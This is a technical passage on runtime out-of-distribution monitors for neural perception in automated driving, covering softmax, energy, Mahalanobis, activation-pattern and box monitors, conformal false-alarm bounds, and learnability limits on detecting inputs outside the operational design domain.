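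The energy score avoids this tuning. It starts from the fact that softmax ignores the overall size of the raw outputs. Outputs of 4, 1 and 0 give a softmax score of 0.94, and so do outputs of 10, 7 and 6, because only the differences count. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the size:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{z_i/T}.$$

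At $T = 1$ the two lists have energies of −4.07 and −10.07. Lower energy should mean a more familiar input, so the monitor raises an alarm when the energy exceeds a threshold, which is set so that the monitor accepts most in-distribution data. In one example, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

On a network trained on CIFAR-10, replacing the plain softmax score with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 over six sets of unfamiliar images from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC improved much less, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the softmax score had the higher AUROC on two of the six sets.

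Training does not determine the level of the energy, because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if every raw output rises by the same amount. This leaves a gap in the argument by Liu and colleagues that training pushes energy down on the training data. Their method works to the extent that networks happen to produce larger outputs for familiar images.

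A monitor can also use all the softmax probabilities $p_j$ instead of only the largest. Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread. A generalised version, $\sum_j p_j^\gamma (1-p_j)^\gamma$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, is more sensitive to small departures from complete confidence. With many classes, the tiny probabilities can together dominate that sum, and the tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes using only the few largest probabilities.

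### Distance from the training data

Other monitors look at the activations in an inner layer and measure how far they lie from those on the training data. For one neuron with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Z-score $(a - \mu)/\sigma$ gives the distance of the activation $a$ from the mean in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to a whole layer and takes into account how the neurons vary together. If $a$ is now the list of activations, $\mu_c$ their mean for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the distance to the nearest class is

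$$D(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(a - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu_c)}.$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $D(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The method, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), assumes that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with a separate mean for each class but one covariance matrix for all. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that the matrix is shared because there are usually too few examples to estimate one per class. For a layer of 200 neurons, each class would need its own estimates of 20,100 variances and covariances.

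The original version also adds a small perturbation to the image, much as ODIN does, and combines several layers with learned weights. *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification* (Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, 2023) classes this version with ODIN among the methods that need out-of-distribution examples for calibration, and the energy score among those that do not. The plain distance on a single layer also needs no such examples.

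### Adapting the scores to object detectors

Researchers developed these scores for classifiers, which give one answer per image, and later adapted the energy score to object detection and segmentation (*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, 2025). But the scores work much worse on an object detector's boxes. Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, tested them on a detector trained on driving scenes. They set each threshold to accept 95% of boxes from driving scenes, then showed the detector images that contained only unknown kinds of objects. The softmax score accepted 81% of the boxes in these images, ODIN 63%, energy 60% and Mahalanobis distance 57%. On a second detector, trained on everyday photographs, Mahalanobis distance accepted 97%.

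Their explanation is that a box's score depends on its size and on whether the image border cuts through it, even when the object is familiar. A single threshold therefore rejects some kinds of familiar boxes more often than others. When they set one to reject 5% of familiar boxes in the driving scenes, the rate ranged from 0% to 36.6% depending on size and position, and was highest for small boxes and boxes at the border. In driving, small boxes are often distant objects, so a monitor with a low average rate of false alarms could still raise them frequently for pedestrians far down the road.

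The PLUM method ranks each box only against familiar boxes that are similar in size and have the same contact with the border. This narrowed the range of false-alarm rates to between 2.6% and 5.8%. Under certain conditions, the ranking also gives a conformal guarantee, a bound on false alarms that holds whatever the distribution of the score. For the driving detector, PLUM accepted 24% of the unknown objects. PLUM does not retrain the detector, and its designers did not use out-of-distribution data to set any part of it.

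PLUM also takes its activations from an earlier layer. A detector's last layers serve only to tell the known classes apart, so they may discard whatever makes an unknown object look different. On the everyday photographs, computing the distance at the earlier layer raised AUROC by 15.7 points, ranking similar boxes together raised it by 6.5, and doing both raised it by 34.5. PLUM also scales the activations to unit length, a step taken from the 2025 method Mahalanobis++.

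A zebra that looked like a horse still passed PLUM's test. In one of the four pairings of data sets, PLUM could partly separate the two image collections using boxes that contained no object, so some of its success there came from differences in the images' style or scenery. The reference boxes also come from training images, and a detector may behave differently on new ones.

### On-off activation patterns

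Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, drew the boundary without a score. Their monitor is an early abstraction monitor, one that replaces the training activations with a simpler set that contains them all. Engineers build and use it as follows:

1. They run the trained network on its training images again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each image they write 1 for every neuron in a chosen layer whose activation is above zero, and 0 for every other neuron. Forty neurons give a word of 40 bits.
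3. They store the words separately for each class.
4. In operation, the monitor looks up the new image's word among those of the predicted class and raises an alarm if it is not there.

A list of words from many thousands of images could be slow to search, so the monitor stores it as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a kind of flow chart that checks one bit after another and merges branches that lead to the same result. Looking up a word takes at most one step per neuron, however many words the diagram holds. BDDs become impractical beyond about 200 variables, so for larger layers the monitor checks only the neurons with the most influence on the answer.

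Requiring an exact match causes too many alarms, so the monitor also accepts words within a chosen Hamming distance (the number of bits in which two words differ) of a stored word. If the stored word is 001, a tolerance of 1 adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons, a tolerance of 2 can add as many as 820 words for each stored word.

The table shows their results for a digit classifier that was wrong on 1.19% of the validation images. The images showed ordinary digits, so the monitor is meant to detect the classifier's errors. The last column can be calculated from the other figures.

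| Hamming tolerance | Images that raise an alarm | Alarms that are real errors | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | about 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | about 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | about 16% |

A higher tolerance makes an alarm more informative, as Cheng and colleagues emphasise, but the monitor with a tolerance of 2 also misses about five errors in six. This trade-off was milder for a stop-sign monitor. Raising its tolerance from 0 to 3 cut alarms from 32.9% to 4.6% of images and increased the share of alarms that were real errors from 10% to 55%.

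The tutorial describes a later monitor, from 2023, that keeps all the words in an array on a graphics processor and compares them in parallel, so it doesn't need a BDD. Other later versions use two bits per neuron to distinguish four ranges of activation instead of two.

### Boxes

An on-off pattern records only whether a neuron was active. A box monitor records how active it was. For each neuron $i$, it stores the smallest and largest activation on the training data, widened by a small margin $\delta$:

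$$m_i = \min_{x \in \mathcal{D}} a_i(x) - \delta, \qquad M_i = \max_{x \in \mathcal{D}} a_i(x) + \delta.$$

The monitor raises an alarm if any neuron's value falls outside its interval $[m_i, M_i]$. Together the intervals form a box with one dimension per neuron. Storing the box takes two numbers per neuron, however large the data set, and checking an input against it takes two comparisons per neuron.

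A single box around varied data contains a lot of empty space. Henzinger and colleagues therefore build separate boxes for each class and, within a class, for each cluster of similar activations. They find the clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a given number of groups, and increase that number until another group brings little improvement. In operation, the monitor accepts an image if its activations fall into any box of the predicted class. It can also check several layers and accept the image only if it passes at every layer.

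Octagons can be tighter than boxes because they also limit the sums and differences of pairs of neurons, but they took 121 seconds for a task that boxes finished in 2. Boxes on four layers also caught more unknown digits than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered more complex shapes but chose boxes, partly because the alternatives require more computation.

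### An example with two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and six training images of pedestrians produce the activations (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2), (7, 8), (8, 7) and (9, 9). The first three might be distant pedestrians and the others near ones. A new image produces (8, 2). Each neuron produced its value during training, but no training image combined a high first value with a low second one.

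A single box with no margin runs from 1 to 9 in both directions, so it contains the new point (8, 2), which lies in an empty corner. If the monitor first splits the data into two clusters, it draws one box from 1 to 3 and another from 7 to 9 in both directions. Neither box contains (8, 2), so the monitor raises an alarm.

For the Mahalanobis distance, treat all six points as a single class. Their mean is (5, 5), and their covariance matrix, dividing by six, is

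$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 9.67 & 9.33 \\ 9.33 & 9.67 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The points spread widely along the rising diagonal, with a standard deviation of 4.36, and hardly at all across it, with a standard deviation of 0.58. The new point lies 4.24 from the mean, entirely across the diagonal, so its distance is $4.24 / 0.58 \approx 7.3$. No training point has a distance above 1.5, so any sensible threshold, such as 3, rejects the new point.

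A second new image, with activations (5, 5), is more difficult. It lies midway between the clusters.

| Monitor | (8, 2) | (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | accepts | accepts |
| Three standard deviations for each neuron | accepts | accepts |
| Two clustered boxes | rejects | rejects |
| On-off patterns, switching at 5 | rejects | accepts |
| The same patterns with a Hamming tolerance of 1 | accepts | accepts |
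| Mahalanobis distance, one class | rejects (7.3) | accepts (0) |
| Mahalanobis distance, each cluster as its own class | rejects (8.5) | rejects (4.2) |

If all six training points are treated as one class, the formula scores (5, 5) as the most familiar point possible, although no training image came near it. The same formula rejects the point if each cluster is a separate class. The point could be a pedestrian at medium distance, whom the detector handles well, or a bin that slightly resembles both groups. The training points can't show which it is, so whether a monitor accepts the point depends on the shape its designers chose for the boundary.

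### The price of assuming a Gaussian

For a neuron with Gaussian activations, limits three standard deviations from the mean cover 99.7% of familiar inputs. Chebyshev's inequality, which does not need the Gaussian assumption, gives a much weaker bound:

$$P\bigl(|a - \mu| \ge k\sigma\bigr) \le \frac{1}{k^2}.$$

For limits $k = 3$ standard deviations from the mean, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that at least 88.9% of inputs lie within them. Guaranteeing 99.7% requires $k = \sqrt{1/0.003} \approx 18$.

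With many neurons the difference becomes much greater. The probability that at least one neuron leaves its interval is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound). In a layer of 200 neurons, each leaves its three-sigma interval for 0.27% of inputs under the Gaussian assumption, so up to 54% of familiar images could raise an alarm. To hold the total to 1%, each neuron may leave its interval for only 0.005% of inputs. The interval must then extend 4.1 standard deviations from the mean if the activations are Gaussian, but 141 under Chebyshev's inequality.

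Limits that wide would reject almost nothing. The tutorial rightly warns against unjustified assumptions, but following its advice to prefer Chebyshev's inequality does not produce a usable monitor for a large layer. Conformal methods, which set thresholds from the ranks of held-out scores, achieve similar protection far more efficiently. All of these bounds limit false alarms on inputs from the same distribution as the data used to set the limits, but they do not limit misses.

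A monitor can also combine many neurons by voting. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues set each neuron's limits at two standard deviations either side of its mean for the predicted class. Even for a familiar image, about 9 of 200 Gaussian neurons would fall outside these limits on average, so the monitor counts the neurons within their limits and raises an alarm only if there are too few. Xu-Darme and colleagues describe a related score that counts neurons outside the range of their training values.

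Hashemi and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by plotting the activations of one random neuron from each monitored layer. Some fitted a Gaussian closely and others did not. Still, at similar false-alarm rates, voting mostly matched or beat the clustered boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, and was clearly better on CIFAR-10, so a rough assumption can give a better monitor than an exact enclosure. Both methods sometimes had low detection rates or many false alarms, which Hashemi and colleagues call a problem for industrial use.

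They also found that later layers worked better. On digits, the fifth of eight layers caught 44.6% of the unfamiliar inputs and the eighth caught 73.5%. Lee and colleagues found the opposite for the final layers of object detectors, so a layer that suits a digit classifier may not suit a pedestrian detector. Their comparison used the Mahalanobis distance, so it does not show which layer a box or a vote should use. In-domain data alone cannot show which layer separates unfamiliar objects best.

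### The race track and the provably robust monitor

Boxes and patterns fit the training data closely, so a small change in an image can raise an alarm. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem on a small laboratory race track, where a network steered a vehicle using camera images. Slight changes in daylight triggered false alarms although the vehicle was inside its ODD. Enlarging the monitor with validation images did not solve the problem, because those images could not cover every small variation either.

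Cheng addresses this by building the monitor from ranges instead of single values. For each training image, an algorithm calculates the lowest and highest activation that each monitored neuron could reach if every input value changed by up to $\Delta$. Suppose a neuron computes $2a - b$ and a training image has $a = b = 1$, so the activation is 1. If $a$ and $b$ may each change by up to 0.1, then $2a$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and $b$ between 0.9 and 1.1, so the activation lies between 0.7 and 1.3. The algorithm repeats this calculation layer by layer. A box monitor then encloses the whole range. A pattern monitor allows both 0 and 1 for any neuron whose range crosses the switching point.

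The monitor is therefore guaranteed never to raise an alarm for an image that differs from some training image by at most $\Delta$ in every value. Engineers can instead apply the perturbation at an inner layer, in which case the bound applies to the differences between activations at that layer.

On the race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At ten images a second, that is one every 80 seconds instead of one every 16. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. Some other monitors in the experiment raised no false alarms, but they hardly ever raised genuine ones either. Choosing $\Delta$ again means assuming how different an input can be and still count as familiar. The calculated ranges can also be wider than those that real perturbations produce, so the monitor can accept inputs from outside the domain.

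### Using a box to verify the rest of the network

Boxes can also help prove that a network never produces a dangerous output. Proving this for every possible image is usually infeasible because the network is too large and nobody can define "the road bends to the right" in terms of pixels. A proof that covers all combinations of pixel values also fails on meaningless images that no camera would record.

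Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, therefore cut the network at layer $l$ and analyse only the layers after it. Let $R$ be the set of dangerous outputs. A solver searches for activations $a$ such that

$$a \in [m_1, M_1] \times \dots \times [m_d, M_d] \quad \text{and} \quad f^L(\dots f^{l+1}(a) \dots) \in R.$$

If no activations in the box can lead to an output in the dangerous set $R$, then no image whose activations lie in the box can produce a dangerous output. During operation, the monitor checks whether each image's activations lie in the box and raises an alarm if they don't, because the proof no longer applies. The proof also covers unfamiliar images whose activations lie in the box, so admitting them does not weaken this guarantee. However, it covers only the property that the engineers specified, and an output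 outside $R$ can still be wrong.

A box with too much empty space can make the proof fail. Suppose that in the two-neuron example the network steers by the second activation minus the first, and any value below −4 is dangerous. The single box contains (9, 1), which gives −8, so the solver reports a danger even though the training points only give differences between −1 and 1. If the monitor also checks that the difference stays within that range, the proof succeeds. Cheng and colleagues had the same problem and, in some cases, also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons.

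They tried the method on a network from Audi that suggests the next point for a car to steer towards, using data from a stretch of German motorway. To express "the road bends to the right", they trained a small classifier on the activations of the layer where they cut the network. They proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends right, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight on at such bends. They suspect this is because of the network itself.

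The small classifier is a weak point because the proof does not cover images in which it misses a right-hand bend. For another property, whether there was traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance, probably because the network's later layers had discarded information that was not needed for steering.

### What the training data guarantee

A box or pattern monitor accepts every input that engineers used to build it, provided the network's prediction stays the same. Henzinger and colleagues state this as a formal proposition, which follows directly from enclosing the data. An alarm therefore means that none of those inputs produced such activations. Cheng and colleagues argue that this certainty makes their pattern monitor easier to certify than a statistical one. However, the certainty is only about the training data. In their digit experiment without tolerance,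 only about one alarm in ten was a real error.

A monitor built only from in-domain data is not guaranteed to reject inputs from outside the domain. Henzinger and colleagues point out that activations inside a box do not show that the input belongs to the class for which the box was made. Even a box with infinite margins accepts all its training data, but it never raises an alarm. Learnability theorems make the general limits precise.

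More in-domain data reduces false alarms. When Henzinger and colleagues added test images of the known classes to the boxes, false alarms on those images necessarily disappeared, and detection of unknown classes often hardly changed. But a monitor may need more images than are available. A traffic-sign data set with fewer than 1,000 training images per class was too small for their boxes, so they used coarser clusters and enlarged each box by 10%.

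The choice of training images also affects the monitor's boundary. Networks misclassify some of their own training data, and the activations for those images are often far from the rest of their class. Because a box must enclose every point, one such image can stretch it across a large empty region. In the two-neuron example, a single misclassified image at (9, 1) would make the upper cluster's box run from 1 to 9 in the second direction and accept (8, 2).

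In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of leaving out misclassified training images. They fitted a simple box monitor, without clustering, once to all the training images and once only to the correctly classified ones. One of their networks had misclassified just 127 of 50,000 training images. They compared both versions in 54 scenarios that included unknown classes, blurred or otherwise altered images, and adversarial attacks.

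Leaving out the misclassified images raised mean error recall from 0.75 to 0.77, so the monitor still missed almost a quarter of the model's errors. Mean precision stayed at 0.68, meaning about a third of the alarms were false. The gain in recall is small compared with the differences between scenarios, but it was consistent enough to be statistically significant. Leaving the images out takes almost no extra work, since the labels already exist.

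## Can a monitor be guaranteed to work without out-of-domain data?

Engineers can use in-domain data to guarantee a limit on a monitor's false alarms, but to guarantee a limit on its misses they must also assume something about the inputs outside the domain. A false alarm here is an in-domain input that the monitor rejects, and a miss is an out-of-domain input that it accepts, whether or not the perception model was right.

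Let $P$ be the distribution of in-domain inputs, $Q$ the distribution of out-of-domain inputs and $A$ the set of inputs that the monitor accepts. The two error rates are

$$\text{false-alarm rate} = P(x \notin A), \qquad \text{miss rate} = Q(x \in A).$$

Engineers can estimate the false-alarm rate by counting alarms on in-domain images, which are samples from $P$. They can't estimate the miss rate this way because it depends on $Q$, and they have no samples from $Q$.

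### Limiting false alarms with a conformal threshold

Suppose engineers set a conformal threshold with 999 in-domain images that they did not use to train the detector or build the monitor. They compute the monitor's suspicion score for each image. If they tolerate 5% false alarms, they take the 950th smallest score as the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm for any higher score.

If a new in-domain image comes from the same source as the 999 calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. It triggers an alarm only if its score is among the 50 highest, which has a probability of 5%. For $N$ calibration scores and a tolerated rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$-th smallest score. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) applies this rule to robots.

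This reasoning requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive video frames are not, because each resembles the one before. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) notes the same problem for recorded trajectories. Images from a summer test drive aren't exchangeable with winter images either, so a monitor calibrated in summer may have a false-alarm rate far above 5% in winter, even if the ODD covers both seasons. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor on familiar tasks and notes that the assumption holds only approximately for new ones.

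The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a company with a single "unlucky" set could get too many false alarms for as long as it uses that set. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, formed 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images from about 530,000 spare images of house numbers. They aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10% with each set, and the actual rates scattered around 10% as theory predicts.

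With 999 calibration scores and a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the actual rate follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution and lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of calibration sets. Engineers who want more certainty can raise the threshold, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives an algorithm for choosing it. Using the 961st smallest score instead of the 950th keeps the rate below 5% for about 95% of calibration sets, but the monitor then also accepts more of the inputs it should reject.

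### Why the same calculation does not limit misses

A conformal threshold guarantees a monitor's false alarm rate even if the monitor's score is useless. For example, a monitor could ignore the image and use a random number as its score. With a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, it would raise an alarm for 5% of in-domain images, as guaranteed. It would also raise an alarm for only 5% of images of snow, fog or anything else outside the domain, and miss the other 95%.

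*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) bounds only false alarms, on the grounds that guaranteeing failure detection requires either assumptions about the OOD scenarios or examples of failures for calibration.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) sets the monitor's threshold using recordings that contain the events to be detected. With a chosen probability, the monitor then catches every such event in a new recording. This guarantee holds only if the new recording is exchangeable with the old ones, so calibrating on light snow gives no guarantee for hail.

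### Misses as a problem in learning theory

Several theorems concern what a monitor can achieve without samples from $Q$. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that for every monitor there is some $Q$ on which it does no better than guessing, even if its designers know $P$ exactly. This is because a score reduces an image to one number, so very different images can share a score. For example, if a monitor scores images by their average brightness, random noise with the same spread of brightness gets the same scores as in-domain images. A monitor that raises an alarm for 5% of in-domain images then also raises one for 5% of the noise.

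Accepting images from some of these distributions is harmless. For example, $Q$ might contain only a few of the streets that occur in $P$. The theorems below therefore focus on the support of each distribution, roughly the set of inputs that can occur under it. Ideally, a monitor accepts every input in the support of $P$ and rejects all others.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, study the same basic setting. A learner, meaning any procedure that builds a monitor from data, trains only on samples from $P$. In operation, a share $\pi$ of inputs comes from $Q$ and the rest from $P$. The monitor's risk is its overall error rate:

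$$R = (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate} + \pi\cdot\text{miss rate}.$$

If 10% of inputs come from outside the operational design domain, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate and a 30% miss rate has a risk of $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 7.5\%$, compared with 10% for a monitor that accepts everything.

The learner has a list of possible pairs $(P, Q)$, which expresses the designers' assumptions, but is not told which pair it faces. Garov and Chaudhuri call detection uniformly learnable if, for any target accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of training samples is enough for every pair on the list. Engineers could then calculate in advance how many images to collect. Detection is non-uniformly learnable if the learner always reaches the target eventually and can determine when to stop, but the number of samples depends on the pair and has no limit that holds for every pair.

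### When detection cannot be learned

Fang and colleagues prove that if every pair is possible, no learner succeeds, however much data it has. The obstacle is overlap between the supports. With the Munich-only ODD of Cheng and colleagues, for example, a photograph of an ordinary street could come from inside or outside the city. It makes sense to reject the photograph if the car is often outside Munich and to accept it if that is rare, but the training images from Munich don't show which is the case. Zhang and colleagues add that when supports overlap, even perfect knowledge of $P$ cannot prevent all errors.

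Fang and colleagues show that even if the supports do not overlap, detection is not learnable when the family of possible monitors has a finite VC dimension, a measure of how flexibly the family can divide inputs into two groups. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. Judging monitors by AUROC instead of risk leads to similar impossibility results.

There is an exception if the number of possible inputs is finite, because a sufficiently flexible learner could memorise every in-domain input. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images even at 28 × 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels.

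Garov and Chaudhuri prove that more flexible monitors do not solve the problem. If the only assumption is that in-domain and out-of-domain inputs have separate supports, detection is not even non-uniformly learnable. Their proof compares two cases. In the first, in-domain inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the second, no in-domain inputs fall in a tiny interval somewhere in that range, and all out-of-domain inputs are at one point inside that interval.

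A thousand training samples would probably look the same in both situations. A learner that fills in the gaps between its training points will accept the hidden point, while one that doesn't will reject almost every new in-domain input. No learner can keep its expected risk below $\pi(1-\pi)$ for all pairs, where $\pi$ is the fraction of inputs from outside the domain. When that fraction is 10%, the bound is 9%, hardly better than the 10% risk from accepting everything.

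A no-free-lunch theorem applies when the assumptions are so loose that arbitrarily large sets of inputs could be divided into in-domain and out-of-domain in any way. Under such assumptions, a learner that has seen only 1,000 of 2,000 in-domain images cannot tell the other 1,000 from 1,000 out-of-domain images.

If the monitor accepts all unseen images, it misses every outside input, and its risk is $\pi$. If it rejects them all, half of the in-domain inputs raise false alarms, and its risk is $(1-\pi)/2$. No learner can guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of these two values. With 10% outside inputs, this bound is 10%, which is the risk of a monitor that accepts everything. More training images do not help, because the same argument applies to a larger set.

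### Assumptions that make it learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri also looked for assumptions strong enough to make detection learnable. One is a known minimum gap between the in-domain and out-of-domain supports. This makes detection non-uniformly learnable, or uniformly learnable if designers also know a limit on the diameter of the in-domain support. Without that limit, the in-domain support can contain any number of separate clusters, and the no-free-lunch theorem applies again.

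The same results hold without a gap if the supports do not overlap and the probability density of either $P$ or $Q$ cannot change faster than a known rate. For instance, the density of $Q$ is zero at every in-domain input, so if it can only rise slowly, few out-of-domain inputs lie close by. The exact condition is Hölder continuity, $|f(x)-f(y)| \le C|x-y|^{\gamma}$ for a density $f$, and designers have to know $C$ and $\gamma$.

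A third assumption is that the in-domain support is convex, with no dents or holes. A learner can then safely accept the convex hull of its training points. In two or more dimensions, however, convexity and separate supports do not guarantee even non-uniform learnability. If almost all in-domain inputs lie on a circle, a polygon drawn through the training points touches the circle only at its corners, so the monitor rejects nearly every new input. Detection becomes non-uniformly learnable if $P$ has a density, which rules out such concentrations on a thin edge. It is still not uniformly learnable, even with a limit on the diameter.

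Convexity is a strong assumption about a neural network's activations. In the earlier example with two neurons, engineers who assumed it would have to accept the point (5, 5), which is midway between two clusters of training images.

### A known gap on a line

Garov and Chaudhuri derive their learners from a general rule called the "Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure". Under this rule, the monitor accepts an input only if no pair that fits both the training data and the assumptions puts that input outside the domain. If the assumption is that in-domain and out-of-domain inputs are more than $\tau$ apart, the monitor can accept everything within a distance $\tau$ of a training point.

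Suppose a monitor reduces each image to one number, and in-domain images are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The designers assume that every outside input is more than 1 away from every in-domain input. The four training points are at 1, 2.5, 6 and 9. The monitor therefore accepts any input within 1 of a training point, which covers the ranges from 0 to 3.5, from 5 to 7 and from 8 to 10.

If the assumption is true, the monitor never misses an outside input, because none can be within 1 of a training point. It raises false alarms between 3.5 and 5 and between 7 and 8, which is 25% of in-domain inputs. Adding training points at 4.2 and 7.6 would eliminate these false alarms. In general, the monitor rejects an in-domain input in the middle of the range only if all $N$ training points are more than 1 away from it. This happens with probability $0.8^N$, which is 11% for 10 points and 1.2% for 20.

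Now suppose the true gap is only 0.3. In-domain inputs run from 0 to 2.9 and from 3.5 to 10, and one kind of outside input always produces 3.2. The four original training points are all still possible. The monitor accepts 3.2 because it is within 1 of the training point at 2.5, so it misses every input of this kind. More training data cannot fix this, because each new point can only enlarge the accepted region. As data is added, false alarms fall towards zero, so a test on in-domain inputs would make the monitor appear to improve.

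A more cautious designer could assume a gap of 0.2. The monitor would then reject 3.2, but it would need far more data. With 20 training points, it would still reject about 44% of in-domain inputs in the middle of the range.

The number of samples needed can grow enormously with the number of dimensions. To show how many samples are enough, Garov and Chaudhuri cover the in-domain region with small cubes and require a training point in every cube that matters. If the diameter limit is ten times the gap, their upper bound on the number of cubes is 20 in one dimension, 800 in two and about $10^{18}$ in ten. Far fewer samples may be enough if real activations fill only a small part of the space, but that too is an assumption about the data.

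### An assumption that in-domain data cannot test

Many monitors built only from in-domain data also depend on a chosen distance, such as a Hamming tolerance, a margin around a box or a limit on the Mahalanobis distance. Cheng's provably robust monitor, which uses a tolerance $\Delta$ around each training image, is especially similar to the gap learner. But the ranges it calculates can be too wide, so it could miss out-of-domain inputs even if the true gap were larger than $\Delta$.

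In-domain data can help engineers choose the distance $\tau$ that gives an acceptable false-alarm rate. They cannot show whether outside inputs lie beyond that distance, because the same training images could occur with a large gap, a small one or none. A single snow image whose activations lie within $\tau$ of a training image's would refute the assumption that outside inputs lie farther away, but out-of-domain samples cannot prove it, since the next kind of snow might come closer than any that engineers have tried. How many samples it takes to support a limit on misses for one specified kind of input is a separate, statistical question.

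For many ODD limits, designers know that there is no gap between data inside and outside the ODD. If the ODD requires visibility of at least 200 metres, images at 201 and 199 metres are practically identical, and it usually matters little whether the monitor separates them. Engineers can train the detector for visibility down to 150 metres and count an accepted image as a miss only if its visibility is below 150 metres. This creates a gap in visibility between the ODD and the images the monitor must reject, but not necessarily a gap in the network's activations.

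Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) write in *GradPCA* that it is unclear whether OOD inputs consistently stay separate from familiar ones in a network's hidden layers. Attackers can also craft images that produce activations like those of familiar inputs.

However, in-domain data can sometimes prove that an alarm is justified. Seleznova and colleagues consider cases in which all in-domain inputs lie in a flat subspace of the feature space. Suppose two neurons always have equal activations on in-domain inputs. An input that produces (8, 2) must then lie outside the support of $P$. An input that produces (20, 20) passes the check, although it may also lie outside the support. The proof also requires engineers to know the subspace exactly or to bound the error in their estimate of it. If in-domain inputs fill the whole feature space, the method detects nothing.

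### How far the theorems apply to real data

The impossibility theorems concern the worst case, as if an adversary examined the learner and then picked the pair of distributions on which it does badly. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that benchmarks have no such adversary, and they suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data have convenient properties such as a gap. They expect average-case analysis to give more positive results.

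Some research supports this view. Zhang and colleagues argue that the data sets commonly paired in tests probably do not overlap, since nobody would expect to draw a house number from a collection of animal and vehicle photographs, even with unlimited samples. They blame errors in the learned model when detectors confuse such data sets. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that detection is learnable when outside images differ clearly in both content and style, though they warn against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

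These arguments are a good reason to build and test monitors, but are much weaker as part of a safety case. Averaging over outside conditions requires a list of them and some idea of how often each occurs, and in-domain data supply neither. The convenient properties may also depend on the network. Seleznova and colleagues tested a detector called ReAct on two networks trained for the same image-classification task. Its average AUROC was 81% on one and 21% on the other, far worse than guessing. A car manufacturer that retrains its detector can't assume that a gap found in the old network remains in the new one.

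A car has an advantage over the learner in the theorems because it receives a stream of images. If a monitor raises an alarm for 5% of in-domain images and 30% of snow images, a hundred images that are not near-copies of each other will usually be enough to tell the two conditions apart. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying such batches. Pooling the alarms does not help detect out-of-domain conditions in which the alarm rate is also 5%.

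A monitor only has to work in the conditions the car could plausibly meet, not against every conceivable $Q$, and the safety case should claim no more than that. If that claim relies on a gap, the safety case should state the distance, the layer in which engineers measured it, the outside conditions it covers, and how hard they tried to find a counterexample.

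## What does out-of-domain data add to a monitor?

Engineers can use out-of-domain data to train the monitor, or the perception model itself, with examples of what to reject, and to choose the monitor's threshold. Either way, they gain samples from $Q$, the distribution of out-of-domain inputs. A monitor trained on snow images will probably catch more snow, but for a safety argument it matters more whether it also catches more hail, or anything else that nobody collected.

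Researchers call such examples outliers. In most experiments, they are photographs from another dataset or photographs of objects for which the model has no class. These are out-of-distribution but not necessarily out-of-domain. For instance, a sofa on a dry road at noon is inside a "dry daylight" ODD.

### An extra detector trained on both kinds of data

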